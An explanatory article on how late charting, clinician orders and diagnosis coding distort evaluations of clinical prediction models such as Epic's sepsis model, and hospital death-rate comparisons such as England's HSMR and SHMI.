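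Late charting can make a model look faster than it was. For example, a nurse might enter a blood pressure at 13:15 but timestamp it 11:30. If a researcher later reruns the model on the finished database, the reading appears at 11:30 and the alarm may go off at 11:45, before the doctor's first order. The live model did not have that reading until 13:15. Such a rerun would exaggerate the model's speed more on a ward whose nurses catch up on charting at the end of a shift than on one whose nurses chart at the bedside.

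*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this leakage, meaning that the model uses information that would not yet have been available. Its other examples are notes that staff write later, laboratory results not yet reported, and discharge codes. Discharge codes can also distort comparisons between hospitals. A code for respiratory failure may describe a complication that began on the fourth day, and a model that treats it as a sign of illness on admission will raise the hospital's expected deaths because of harm that happened there.

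Yang and colleagues distinguish leakage from a second problem that correct timestamps do not prevent. The doctor's antibiotic order was in the record at 12:45, so the model could legitimately use it, but the order already reflected the doctor's judgement. Such traces are informative, and Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and care-team activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record.

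Official definitions of sepsis place time zero at different points. In the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the median time from arrival to time zero was 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. The model's AUROC rose in the same order. A later time zero gives a model more data and more of the doctors' reactions, although the three definitions also select different patients. Doctors would often act well before time zero. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before time zero under Sepsis-3.

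### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic replaced it in 2022, but Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations from 2013 to 2015, using a billing code for sepsis as the outcome label. The model adds up weighted predictors, including vital signs, blood results, other illnesses and orders for common antibiotics, and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alarm at a score between 5 and 8.

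The sepsis prediction tool's developers reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they had set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, pointed out that the model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and that clinicians miss some cases.

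An early outside test used the same kind of label. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, analysed 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.62 for the early warning score already in use there. But the model's score reached 5 a median of 7 hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test. Part of that delay arose because the hospitals did not run the model in their emergency departments, and the typical patient got a first score 7 hours after admission.

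Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan's academic medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the patient either met the Adult Sepsis Event criteria or had a sepsis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

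The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alarms for 18% of all stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one alarm in eight was correct. Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted the patients whom an alarm might have helped, meaning septic patients the model flagged who had not received antibiotics in time. There were 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

The Michigan team changed the patients, the label and time zero all at once, so the fall from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 cannot be attributed to any one of them. The label alone could account for some of the fall, since codes favour severe cases. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis but said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

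### Counting only the scores from before an order

In 2019, *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* proposed checking for this problem by counting how many of a model's correct alarms came after staff had given intravenous antibiotics or taken blood cultures. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, recalculated the accuracy of Epic's model without the scores produced after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They treated orders for blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or intravenous fluids as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Lactate was the first order in nearly half the cases.

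| Scores that count | AUROC | Alarms that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, 5% of alarms were correct and 4.9% of patients had sepsis, so the hospital would have done about as well by picking patients at random. Discarding only the scores that followed a blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while discarding only those that followed an order for fluids barely changed it (0.61). Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order blood cultures when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

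These results also help to explain which scores the 2021 study left out. According to the university's account, the team removed scores from after a clinician had intervened, but Kamran and colleagues describe the earlier Michigan evaluation as using scores from before the onset of sepsis. The middle row follows that rule, and its AUROC of 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from 2021. A strict cut-off at the first order would probably have given a much lower figure.

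University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests that the model may be "cribbing" doctors' suspicions. That explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also makes the task harder. The typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Between the middle and last rows, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The 0.06 difference is the best available sign of how much Epic's model depended on the orders, but it is a rough one. A worried doctor may also ask for more vital signs, and Yang and colleagues warn that changing the cut-off changes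 the mix of patients and predictions.

The scoring rule itself may have pushed the AUROC below 0.5. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria 5 hours after admission, while the median patient without it stayed for 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, the first patient gets 15 scores and the second gets 258, and the evaluator uses each patient's highest score. If the scores were random, the septic patient would have the higher maximum 15 times in 273, for an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly and differ between patients, so the effect is much weaker, and patients whose scores stop at an order have a shorter window. But the effect still lowers the AUROC, and it grows as patients who never develop sepsis stay longer. A hospital that discharges those patients sooner could get a higher AUROC from the same model.

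### Was the alarm earlier than simpler scores?

Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, compared the timing of Epic's sepsis model with that of three simpler scores, SIRS, qSOFA and SOFA, at five hospitals in one North Carolina health system. SIRS counts signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, and qSOFA is a short bedside version of SOFA. The study covered 60,507 admissions from June 2019 to December 2020, of which 1,324 met the Adult Sepsis Event criteria.

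Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and an antibiotic order raises that score by an unknown amount. Schertz and colleagues therefore set time zero 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. The table gives the results for a threshold of 8. Its last row covers the whole stay, and the other rows cover the 1,324 sepsis cases.

| | Epic's model | SIRS | qSOFA | SOFA |
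|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive by time zero | 19.7% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| Positive only later | 65.5% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| Never positive | 14.8% | 4.8% | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| Median delay after time zero, if ever positive | 68 minutes | 7 minutes | 74 minutes | 28 minutes |
| False positive rate | 27% | 58% | 31% | 57% |

Epic's model was positive in time for only one septic patient in five. SIRS was positive in time for twice as many, but it also flagged more than half of the patients without sepsis, and a rule that flags most people will flag many of them early. Four of the five hospitals also had a live SIRS alarm in the emergency department, which may have improved SIRS's result by prompting some doctors to order cultures. SIRS was still the earliest and Epic's model the latest when Schertz and colleagues measured from the onset of organ failure instead.

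Epic objected to the study's threshold. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, an American trade publication, that each organisation chooses its own, that most use one several points lower, and that a lower one gives earlier alarms. The last point is true because a rising score reaches a lower threshold sooner. Epic's model also had the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. But the study's threshold of 8 was within the range that Epic recommended, and lowering it to 5 raised the false positive rate from 27% to 47%.

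Results at a lower threshold were also discouraging. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, with the alarm threshold set at 6. The median alarm came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. Over the whole visit, the alarm went off for 41% of the septic patients, and 31% of alarms were for patients with sepsis. When the researchers required sepsis to occur within six hours, these figures fell to 14.7% and 7.6%.

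Epic began redesigning the model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared. The version it released in 2022 uses Sepsis-3 as its outcome. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model. Epic later said that hospitals using the new version had seen earlier alarms and fewer false ones. In the 2026 test by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they moved time zero to the first order.

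### Quick staff and slow staff

A hospital whose staff order tests early gives a model more informative inputs but less time to raise an alarm before staff act. In an invented example, two hospitals each admit 100 patients with sepsis, who all meet the criteria six hours after arrival. Abnormal vital signs alone trigger the model's alarm at hour 4 in 40% of them, and an order for blood cultures triggers it immediately. Staff at the quick hospital order cultures at hour 2 for 80 patients, while staff at the slow one order them at hour 5 for 30. The other patients at both hospitals get no cultures before hour 6, and abnormal vital signs are equally common in patients with and without an early order.

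| Time zero | Cases flagged in time, quick hospital | Cases flagged in time, slow hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 88% | 58% |
| First order, or criteria met if that came first | 8% | 40% |

The model works much better at the quick hospital by the first measure, although 80 of its 88 successes there repeat a doctor's suspicion. It is nearly useless there by the second measure, because doctors already suspect most of the cases it could find. An evaluator who used only one of these measures could easily mistake a difference in how quickly the staffs act for a difference in how well the model suits each hospital's patients.

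The ranking of published figures can reverse in the same way. Colorado's AUROC of 0.73 is higher than Michigan's 0.62 from before the criteria were met, but lower than Michigan's 0.87 for the whole stay. The whole-stay figure may be the fairer comparison, because Colorado's label was a discharge code, which is not tied to a time that could serve as a cut-off. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the first version. Kamran and colleagues got a wider range, 0.47 to 0.87, from one hospital's scores by changing which ones they counted.

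Putting time zero at the first order does not make hospitals fully comparable, because clinicians at different hospitals place orders for different reasons. Yang and colleagues note that a test may reflect a screening protocol rather than a suspicion, while written suspicions depend on how promptly and consistently doctors make notes. At Michigan, 38% of lactate orders came from a preset order bundle. Discarding every score after the first lactate order would cut short the records of two-thirds of intensive care patients at the Boston hospital but only one in nine in Memphis. Nobody suspected sepsis in many of those Boston patients.

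## Diagnosis coding and hospital death-rate comparisons

A discharge code does not show when an illness began, so it is a poor guide to a patient's condition on arrival. National comparisons of hospital deaths still use these codes because hospitals already produce them for billing and no other data describe the illnesses of every patient in a country.

England has two such comparisons, and both are O/E ratios. Brian Jarman and colleagues introduced the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) in 1999, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence published the results in an annual guide. The HSMR multiplies the O/E ratio by 100, so 118 means 18% more deaths than expected. The official indicator came later and also counts deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 9.3 million discharges and 282,000 deaths at 118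 trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, from April 2025 to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected and eight had fewer. NHS England describes a high figure as a "smoke alarm" that calls for investigation, and says the indicator does not measure quality of care.

### From codes to expected deaths

Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR). Coders give each admission a primary diagnosis, the main problem doctors treated, and secondary diagnoses, which include the patient's other illnesses. The HSMR covers the 56 groups of primary diagnosis that account for 80% of hospital deaths. For each group, analysts use admissions from all English hospitals to fit a formula that estimates a patient's probability of death from characteristics such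 as age, sex, whether the admission was an emergency, and the Charlson index, a score that gives points for serious illnesses among the secondary diagnoses.

Each additional illness that counts towards the index tends to raise expected deaths. The official ratio uses up to 19 secondary codes per record, so NHS England's *SHMI depth of coding contextual indicators* (2026) report the average number per record, known as the depth of coding. NHS England warns that a high average may mean that patients are sicker or only that the hospital codes differently.

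This example uses an invented hospital with 10,000 admissions and 535 deaths. It takes two realistic death risks from *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), which reports that 2% of patients with a Charlson score of 0 died, compared with 15% of those with a score above 5. The example assumes a 6% risk for scores in between, and shows what happens if the hospital codes less than the average hospital, about the same, or more.

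| | Codes less | Codes the same | Codes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 0 (2% risk) | 5,700 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Patients with a score of 1 to 5 (6% risk) | 3,100 | 3,500 | 3,650 |
| Patients with a score above 5 (15% risk) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,850 |
| Expected deaths | 480 | 535 | 587 |
| Observed deaths | 535 | 535 | 535 |
| O/E ratio | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The patients and their care are the same in every column. Even if every code in the last column is accurate, the hospital still looks better in the comparison, because the risk assigned to each illness was estimated from hospitals that record fewer illnesses. The real effect would usually be smaller, since the formulas also use age and primary diagnosis, which carry some of the same information as the recorded illnesses.

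Analysts refit the HSMR every year, so a hospital's ratio depends on how it codes relative to the others. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that, according to CHKS, a competitor of Dr Foster, the national average rose from about three codes per patient in April 2005 to four in June 2009. If a hospital had stayed at three, its expected deaths would have fallen although nothing at the hospital had changed. The article also describes a graph from the Dr Foster Unit, Jarman's own group at Imperial College London. The points scatter widely, but a hospital with 2.5 codes per patient typically had an HSMR 15 to 20 points higher than one with 5.5 to 6.

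### The Shropshire hospitals

The Shrewsbury and Telford trust in Shropshire was labelled a high-mortality trust after its hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) rose from 99 in 2008/09 to 118 a year later. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, used 74,860 admissions over three years to find out why. They began by analysing the trust's two hospitals separately.

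| HSMR | 2007/08 | 2008/09 | 2009/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trust | 105 | 99 | 118 |
| Royal Shrewsbury Hospital | 101 | 95 | 110 |
| Princess Royal Hospital, Telford | 109 | 105 | 130 |

They then plotted observed and expected deaths month by month. Observed deaths were fairly stable at both hospitals, but expected deaths fell and stayed below their three-year average for ten months in a row at Telford and eight at Shrewsbury. If observed deaths at Telford had stayed exactly constant, a rise in its mortality ratio from 105 to 130 would mean that expected deaths had dropped by 19%.

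Expected deaths can fall because patients are healthier, so Mohammed and Stevens looked for signs of that. The share of patients who died, the share of emergencies and the average age had hardly changed. Patients at Telford were staying longer, whereas healthier patients would have shorter stays. But the number of secondary codes per admission at Telford had fallen, and so had the average Charlson score. Mohammed and Stevens conclude that the expected deaths were probably too low, though they could not say by how much. The trust reviewed case notes itself and reported no significant concerns about care.

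The Shrewsbury figures complicate this explanation. Coders there recorded more illnesses in 2009/10 and the Charlson score rose, which should have raised expected deaths, but expected deaths fell and the ratio rose by 15 points. Something other than local coding must have lowered expected deaths, plausibly the annual refit. When death rates fall nationally or other hospitals code more, the refitted formula gives the same patient a lower risk. If that affected both hospitals equally, poorer coding at Telford accounts for at most 10 points of the 25-point rise in its ratio. This figure is rough, because an exceptional number of deaths at Shrewsbury in December 2009, during the swine flu epidemic, also raised that hospital's ratio.

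### Palliative care codes

The palliative care code, Z51.5, can affect the ratio far more than an ordinary secondary diagnosis. Coders use it for patients whose care aims to relieve symptoms when doctors no longer expect a cure. The HSMR gave these patients a high predicted risk so that deaths nobody could have prevented would not count against hospitals.

Hospitals recorded the code for fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and 1,800 a month in 2009, according to Straight Statistics, and they differed widely in how often they used it. The last row of the table comes from CHKS (2011).

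| Period | Average share of deaths with the code | Trusts that used it most |
|---|---|---|
| 2007/08 | 5% | As high as 20% |
| 2008/09 | 7.8% | Some above 50% |
| April to June 2009 | 11.3% | Five above 30% |
| 2010/11 | 16.4% | 39% (the lowest was under 2%) |

Walsall's HSMR fell by more than 30% in three years, and Dr Foster named it among the most improved hospitals. Walsall's medical director believed that palliative care coding accounted for a third of the recent improvement. Walsall may still have used the code correctly, because more people die in hospital in areas with few hospices.

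*Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), a slide deck from Telstra Health, the company that later produced the HSMR, describes the drawbacks of both including and excluding the palliative care code. Trusts with a palliative care team on site were more likely to record the code, so adjusting for it penalised trusts without one. But among patients with blood poisoning, those with the code were four times as likely to die as those without it. Leaving the code out of the adjustment would penalise trusts that looked after more dying patients, and doing so made the formula less accurate for every diagnosis group.

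Telstra Health also considered counting the palliative care code only if it applied on admission. In 2021/22, 2.8% of admissions in the HSMR groups had the code at some point in the stay, but only 1.5% had it on admission, so nearly half of these admissions got the code later. Like discharge codes for complications, a late palliative care code can hide poor care by raising expected deaths. Counting only codes from admission would prevent this, but it would not narrow the gap between the trusts that used the code most and least, which was 2.6 percentage points under either rule.

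In 2022, Telstra Health recommended keeping the adjustment for palliative care. Two years later, the company dropped it from a redesigned version of the ratio called HSMR+, and Barclay (2024), its head of statistics, gave inconsistency and bias as the reasons. The official ratio, the SHMI, does not adjust for palliative care. NHS England's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) instead gives each trust's palliative care figures alongside the ratio, because trusts still differ considerably in how they record such care.

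### When the same entry means different things

The two researchers behind the Shropshire study had helped write a more general critique four years earlier. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) argue in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* that adjustment can make a comparison less fair than raw death rates would. Adjustment relies on a risk factor having the same relationship with death at every hospital. They call assuming this when it is false the "constant risk fallacy".

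Hospitals that record comorbidity (a patient's other illnesses) differently can have different death ratios even when their care is equally good. In one invented example, two hospitals each treat 7,000 patients equally well, and 1,500 die at each. The first records comorbidity correctly and has 1,500 expected deaths, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, is 100. The second records too little, so a patient whose true comorbidity score is 6 may get anything from 2 to 6. This lowers its expected deaths to 743 and raises its ratio to 202.

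The relationship between a recorded variable and the risk of death can differ between hospitals even when every entry is accurate. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) assigns a higher risk of death to emergency admissions. If a hospital admits many people with minor problems as emergencies and sends them home the same day, they are also assigned the higher risk, and the hospital's expected deaths rise. Mohammed and colleagues suggest asking whether a patient's recorded value would be different if the patient had gone to another hospital. It could be for comorbidity and emergency admission, but not for age or sex.

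Researchers tested whether risk factors mean the same thing at different hospitals, using four hospitals in the West Midlands with HSMRs from 88 to 143. If they do, a factor's link with death should not depend on the hospital once the formula has allowed for it. The Charlson index's link with death did depend on the hospital. At the hospital with the highest ratio, each point on the index raised the odds of death by up to 7% more than the formula allowed. At the hospital with the lowest ratio, the effect was up to 8% weaker than the formula allowed. That hospital also recorded the most illnesses per patient, yet its crude death rate, length of stay and share of emergencies did not suggest that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals coded more, the differences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, although the last period covered only seven months, so small differences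 would have been harder to detect.

Emergency admissions are a less convincing explanation for the gap in ratios. Same-day stays made up between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergencies, depending on the hospital and year. Across the four hospitals, 46 in 1,000 emergency patients with a same-day stay died, compared with 107 in 1,000 of those who stayed longer. By those figures, the average emergency patient would have a 10.1% risk of death at the hospital with the fewest same-day stays and 9.5% at the one with the most. That is a relative difference of about 6%, while the highest ratio was 63% above the lowest.

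Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that a different relationship with death could also reflect worse care for the sickest patients, and that no statistical method can separate the two explanations. They examined only four hospitals and called for the work to be repeated nationally. The regional health authority commissioned the study.

### The defenders' reply

Jarman's group did not dispute that coding affects the ratio. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied that what matters is the size of the effect, and that the example with ratios of 100 and 202 was extreme and artificial. In a later online response, *Some background to this article* (2011), the group wrote that coding has a smaller effect in any one year than critics suspect. It argued that whether a hospital scores 118 or 122 makes no difference for a screening tool.

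*Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites an analysis in which leaving out comorbidity changed the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) by more than five points at only 16% of trusts. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* examined what trusts did after receiving a warning about deaths from heart attacks or sepsis. Most changed their data, but the changes made them look worse, raising their relative risk of death by 1% to 5% on average.

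The strongest case for defenders of the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) is Mid Staffordshire, one of the four hospitals in the critical study. Its HSMR was 127 in 2005/06, and managers put much of their effort into checking whether poor recording was to blame. The health regulator then found poor standards of care and unnecessary deaths. Basildon and Thurrock, which had the worst HSMR in England in the 2009 guide, responded by recruiting more coders. Jarman pointed out that inspectors found poor care there too.

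But the Mid Staffordshire figures also show how coding can make a hospital appear to recover. Bottle and colleagues traced the fall in the trust's mortality ratio from its peak of 138 in early 2006. Until early 2008 the crude death rate rose slightly, and the ratio fell because expected deaths went up. The average comorbidity score rose from 2.8 in 2006/07 to 4.7 in 2008/09, and Bottle and colleagues thought it unlikely that the patients had really changed. Observed deaths dropped sharply only from spring 2008, when the regulator began its investigation. Dr Foster's 2009 guide listed the trust among the most improved in the country. Its ratio for hip fractures was 19.87, about a fifth of the expected deaths, which the trust attributed to better coding.

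Small shifts also matter to trusts near a threshold. English hospitals have to move records of same-day emergency care, in which patients are treated without a ward admission, from the inpatient database to the emergency one. Telstra Health UK estimated the effect by removing such patients who survived from the 2023/24 data. Observed deaths stayed the same, but expected deaths fell because each removed patient had a small predicted risk of death. The HSMR rose at every trust, by 3.7 points on average and by up to 13.9. Eleven trusts would move from the expected range to above it, and another twelve from below the range into it. This is probably an upper limit, because Telstra Health UK used a broad definition of same-day care and did not refit the formula.

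The dispute is hard to settle because the ratios vary so much. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 trusts fell outside limits that only 0.2% would cross by chance. They concede that the plot cannot show how much of the excess is due to care rather than other factors.

### Pneumonia recorded as sepsis

Secondary codes change a patient's calculated risk, while the primary diagnosis can remove the patient from the comparison altogether. American death rates for pneumonia covered patients whose principal (primary) diagnosis was pneumonia. If a patient with severe pneumonia also had sepsis or respiratory failure, a coder might list that condition first, which excluded the patient from the pneumonia figures.

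Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2012), in *Association of diagnostic coding with trends in hospitalizations and mortality of patients with pneumonia*, measured the effect in a large national sample of hospital stays. The table gives admissions per 1,000 people and the share of patients who died in hospital.

| Principal diagnosis | Admissions, 2003 | Admissions, 2009 | Died, 2003 | Died, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
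| Pneumonia | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Sepsis, with pneumonia second | 0.4 | 1.1 | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Respiratory failure, with pneumonia second | 0.44 | 0.48 | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| All three together | 6.3 | 5.6 | 8.3% | 8.8% |

Mortality fell in every group but rose overall, which is possible because the two high-risk groups grew from 13% to 28% of patients. When coders move a patient with a 15% risk of death from the pneumonia group to the sepsis group, the average risk falls in both groups because her risk is above the pneumonia average and below the sepsis average.

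Total mortality also looks different after adjustment for other illnesses, falling from 8.3% to 7.8%. This could mean that patients were sicker and care had improved, or that coders were recording the same illnesses more often.

Ruhnke, Perraillon and Cutler (2013), in *Mortality Reduction among Pneumonia Patients Still Substantial*, objected that most of the improvement had come before 2003. They compared 1993 with 2005 and adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. The odds of death in 2005 were 0.50 times those in 1993 for patients with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis, and 0.70 times for all three groups together. So coding accounted for only part of the improvement. They think more vaccination and better use of antibiotics explain much of the rest.

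Their adjusted figure may still be too favourable. By their paper's counts, the three groups' combined raw death rate fell from 8.4% in 1993–95 to 7.3% in 2003–05, an odds ratio of 0.86. Much of the further drop to 0.70 therefore depends on the adjustment. Patients had become older, which coders cannot influence, but several recorded illnesses had also become more common in all three groups.

Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia*, calculated adjusted death rates at 329 American hospitals, first for patients with pneumonia as the principal diagnosis, then also including pneumonia patients whose principal diagnosis was sepsis or respiratory failure. Adding these patients changed the category (better than average, worse than average or neither) of 28.3% of hospitals. Of the fifth of hospitals that used sepsis and respiratory failure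 as the principal diagnosis most often, 40.9% moved to a worse category and 7.6% to a better one. Of the fifth that used them least, 20.0% moved to a better category and none to a worse one.

The narrow measure had thus favoured hospitals that readily coded sepsis. The broad measure may not be accurate either, because some of those hospitals may have admitted more severe cases than the adjustment could capture. The researchers also counted only deaths in hospital, while the public measure counted deaths within 30 days. Still, the two measures differ in the direction that recoding would produce, which agrees with the comparisons of sepsis codes against clinical data.

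### What hospitals gain from fuller coding

Payment and public ranking both reward hospitals that record more illness. Infection Control Today lists broader guidelines, a national awareness campaign and higher payments for sepsis and respiratory failure as possible reasons for the rise in sepsis codes. MDedge reports that Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, also bases hospital payments partly on pneumonia death rates. A hospital that lists sepsis rather than pneumonia as the main diagnosis could therefore earn more for the stay and improve its pneumonia figures.

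English hospitals had similar reasons, since codes determine both their payments and their expected deaths. When the official ratio was new, more than half of the trusts that did badly blamed coding, and palliative care in particular, according to HSJ's *Trusts blame high SHMIs on poor coding*. Bottle and colleagues see a benefit, because a hospital that finds its ratio is falsely high has a reason to improve its records. But hospitals improve their records at different times, so those that do so early look better in comparisons than those that have not started.

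Changes in diagnosis coding may also distort readmission rates. Since 2012 Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients are readmitted within 30 days, after adjusting for their recorded illnesses. Adjusted rates for the targeted conditions fell. But in 2011 Medicare's claims system began accepting up to 25 diagnoses per stay instead of about ten, and a longer list raises a patient's expected chance of readmission. Health economists critical of the programme attribute about half of the fall to this change. The programme's defenders reply that unadjusted readmission rates, which secondary codes do not affect, fell too.

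Software that drafts notes from recorded conversations or suggests codes to coders could have a similar effect. If it picks up long-standing illnesses that doctors used to leave out, expected deaths will rise although the patients are the same. In the invented hospital above, going from average to above-average coding lowered the O/E ratio from 1.00 to 0.91, and the first hospitals to adopt such software could gain in the same way. The checks that Mohammed and Stevens made in Shropshire would help detect this. If the comorbidity score jumps when the software is introduced but age, emergencies and length of stay don't change, the software is the likely cause. Widespread use could eventually make hospitals more comparable, provided they use similar products and doctors review the suggestions in similar ways.

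### Models that use more codes

Machine-learning models can use hundreds of diagnosis codes, whereas the HSMR relied on a short list. HSMR+ expands that list but is not a machine-learning model. According to Barclay, it considers 32 other illnesses instead of 17 and adds a frailty index.

More codes describe patients in more detail, but not necessarily more accurately. Schwarzkopf and colleagues compared the codes of sepsis patients at ten German hospitals with the full charts. The share of real cases that had a code ranged from 0.9% for stomach ulcers to 96.2% for an earlier organ transplant, with a median of 53.2%. Comorbidity scores calculated from codes and from charts had a correlation of 0.59 for the Charlson index and 0.42 for the Elixhauser index, which covers more illnesses and which HSMR+ has adopted. English coding may be better, but these results are a reason not to assume that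 the longer list gives a fairer comparison.

Errors in many codes are unlikely to cancel out within a hospital, because the same coders, working from similar notes, tend to leave out many kinds of illness at once. If a hospital records a fifth fewer secondary illnesses of every kind than the average hospital, and those codes account for 20% of its expected deaths, its expected deaths fall by roughly 4%. In a more flexible model that relies on the codes for 50%, they fall by roughly 10%. The number of codes matters less than how much of the predicted risk depends on them. A longer list can help when only one code is unreliable, because other codes for related conditions may make up for it.

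A flexible model can also learn a hospital's coding habits. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites a study which found that, in some English hospitals, patients with more recorded illnesses were less likely to die. One possible reason is that coders list mild long-standing conditions when a patient has nothing more serious to record. A model trained at such a hospital could associate a code for high blood pressure with a lower risk of death, and it would then underestimate the risk at a hospital where coders list high blood pressure for everyone who has it.

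## Why one model scores differently at different hospitals

A model that has learned one hospital's coding habits will probably perform worse at another. Even a model without this problem may perform worse, because the new hospital has sicker patients or because the developers overestimated the model's performance from the start. So if a model has an AUROC of 0.82 at one hospital and 0.92 at another, the gap may come from recording practice, case mix, the model itself or some combination of these.

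### Where a gap can come from

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) divides the causes into experimental ones, which careful developers can avoid, and inherent ones, which come from the way hospitals produce data. Recording practice contributes to both.

| Cause | Group | Does recording practice play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting: the model relies on chance patterns in its training data | Experimental | No |
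| Leaks: the training data hold information that nobody would have at the bedside | Experimental | Often, through late entries and discharge codes |
| Different definitions: two hospitals use one name for different variables | Experimental | Yes |
| Wrong question: users ask something the model does not predict | Experimental | No |
| Different rates of the causes of disease, such as diet or age | Inherent | No, this is case mix |
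| Local processes: how, when and in whom staff observe something | Inherent | Yes |

Definitions can differ even where hospitals follow the same standard. Two hospitals that both use LOINC, a common set of codes for laboratory tests, may give equivalent tests different codes. A model can also predict something other than what its developers need to know. A 1997 model estimated the risk of death for pneumonia patients in hospital, but its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home. The model gave people with asthma a low risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

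Lasko and colleagues think local processes are hard to remove because almost everything in a record depends on them. With enough data, a model can learn what it means that a particular machine took an X-ray or that staff ran a test at a weekend. They consider this legitimate, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered a film and why. They argue that inherent causes drive many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how much each group of causes contributes.

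Homer Warner's 1961 model for diagnosing heart disease, the first of its kind, failed on data from elsewhere. In the 1970s the physician Alvan Feinstein rejected probabilistic diagnosis altogether, partly because the accuracy and definitions of clinical observations varied between sites.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can ever declare a prediction model validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In one of their examples, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours. After allowing for the type of tumour, differences between clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in whether a woman's record showed hormone treatment. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone treatment.

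Their example of change over time is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, which researchers checked on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011 the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the O/E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. The researchers suggested that surgeons had become more willing to operate on high-risk patients as care improved. Fuller recording of patients' illnesses would produce the same pattern.

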